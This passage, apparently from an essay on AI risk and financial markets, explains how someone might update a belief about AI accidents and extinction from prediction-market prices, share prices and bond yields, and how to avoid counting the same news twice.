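Now suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI accident kills at least 1,000 people within two years. Traders have staked millions of dollars on it, and the price rises from 4 to 8 cents, which multiplies the odds it implies by about 2.1. The woman had put the chance of such an accident at 10%. If the traders are well informed and have seen evidence that she hasn't, she should multiply her own odds by the same factor, which gives 18.8%. Otherwise, she should stay at 10%. With w = 0.7, the weighted average is 16.2%.

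This is a large change, but only in her belief about the accident. Its effect on her estimate of extinction depends on how she thinks the two are connected. Suppose she thinks the chance of eventual extinction is 28% if the accident happens and 8% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate then rises from 10% to 11.2%. So even a contract that does well on most of the four questions moves her belief about extinction by little more than one percentage point.

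Under another theory, the effect could be much larger or reversed. If AI disasters follow a power law, as *The curve of AI death* suggests, and its slope stays fixed, accidents of every size become more frequent together, and a 10% chance of extinction would also rise to about 16%. Someone who thinks a deadly accident would frighten governments into effective action might instead lower her estimate of the chance of extinction.

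Legislation may also make it harder for exchanges to list such a contract. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, an individual's death, war or American military operations (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The ban would cover a terrorist attack planned with AI, though not obviously an industrial accident that kills a thousand people. If the bill becomes law, a contract might have to exclude deliberate misuse, which is part of the danger from AI.

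### Reading several prices together

Different fears should move different combinations of prices. The table shows the direction that earlier arguments predict for each, if nothing else changes.

| What investors come to expect | AI shares | Real yields | Contract on regulation | Contract on a survivable incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A costly law | Fall | Little change | Rises | Falls if the law would work |
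| Sudden extinction | Fall about as much as long-term bonds | Rise, if savers react | Little change | Little change |
| A disaster that people survive | Fall | Fall | May rise | Rises |
| Higher inflation | Usually fall | Often rise | Little change | Little change |

The contract on regulation is especially useful when shares fall. Event studies measure how prices move around a piece of news, but *How Prediction Markets can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) warns that the results are very sensitive to researchers' choices and to outside events. A prediction contract helps by showing how much the chance of a particular event has changed.

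Suppose that on the day AI shares fall 15%, a contract on the strict law rises from 20 to 50 cents. In the model, that change in the chance of mitigation explains a fall of 13.5%. If a higher hazard caused the remaining 1.5 points, the hazard would have to be 21%, about twice what it was. But AI shares often move by a percentage point or two for no clear reason. Because the hazard of extinction affects share prices so little, ordinary noise can look like a doubling of the hazard.

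The calculation also needs a contract with a reliable price. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports that Polymarket's contract on such a bill stood at 13 cents on 30 May, and that traders had exchanged only about $99,000 on it since November 2025.

Bond yields help to check whether investors feared extinction. If investors had added one percentage point to the chance of extinction within ten years, the 10-year yield should have risen by about 0.1 percentage points. Stanciuc reports that the ordinary 10-year Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November. This fits fear of a costly law better than fear of extinction, although investors moving from shares into bonds could have hidden a small rise.

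Combinations of prices can mislead too. On 14 September, AI shares fell around the world after industry leaders called for a slowdown for the safety of humanity, and the 10-year yield reached 5%. The table predicts this combination when investors fear extinction. But *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe) attributes the rise in the yield to oil prices. Shareholders also had another reason to sell, because that day's news included a Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Someone who looked at shares and yields but not at oil could easily have mistaken these moves for fear of extinction.

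Bond and colleagues show that a regulator with moderately good information of its own can avoid some misreadings by watching a company's share and debt prices together, or by publishing what it knows before trading starts. Neither method works if its information is poor, so a regulator that wants to learn from AI share prices would still need to test the models.

### Counting the same news twice

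The September warning also shows how easy it is to count the same evidence twice. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 147 points, well under 1%, after the executives' call. Suppose the woman reads their warning, decides that it is twice as likely if the danger is high as if it is low, and raises her belief that the danger is high from 10% to 18%. She then sees that AI shares have fallen, treats this as new evidence of the same strength, and raises her belief to 31%. But if the shares fell only because investors had read the same warning, she should have stayed at 18%.

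The correct calculation is

odds after both = odds before × ratio for the news × ratio for the price, given the news

The last ratio is how much more probable the fall would be with high danger than with low danger, now that everybody has read the warning. If shares would fall by about this much in either case, the ratio is one. A much larger fall might mean that some investors knew more than the executives had said, or that investors expected a stricter law. If shares, a contract on regulation and a poll of forecasters all move after the same warning, she can't multiply three separate ratios unless each group added information of its own.

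The same care applies to calm markets. If the woman arrived at her 10% after years of hearing that investors weren't worried, she may already have allowed for their calm. In that case, lowering the figure to 8.2% would count it twice. She should apply the ratio to what she would have believed had she never seen a market price, but few people can know that precisely.
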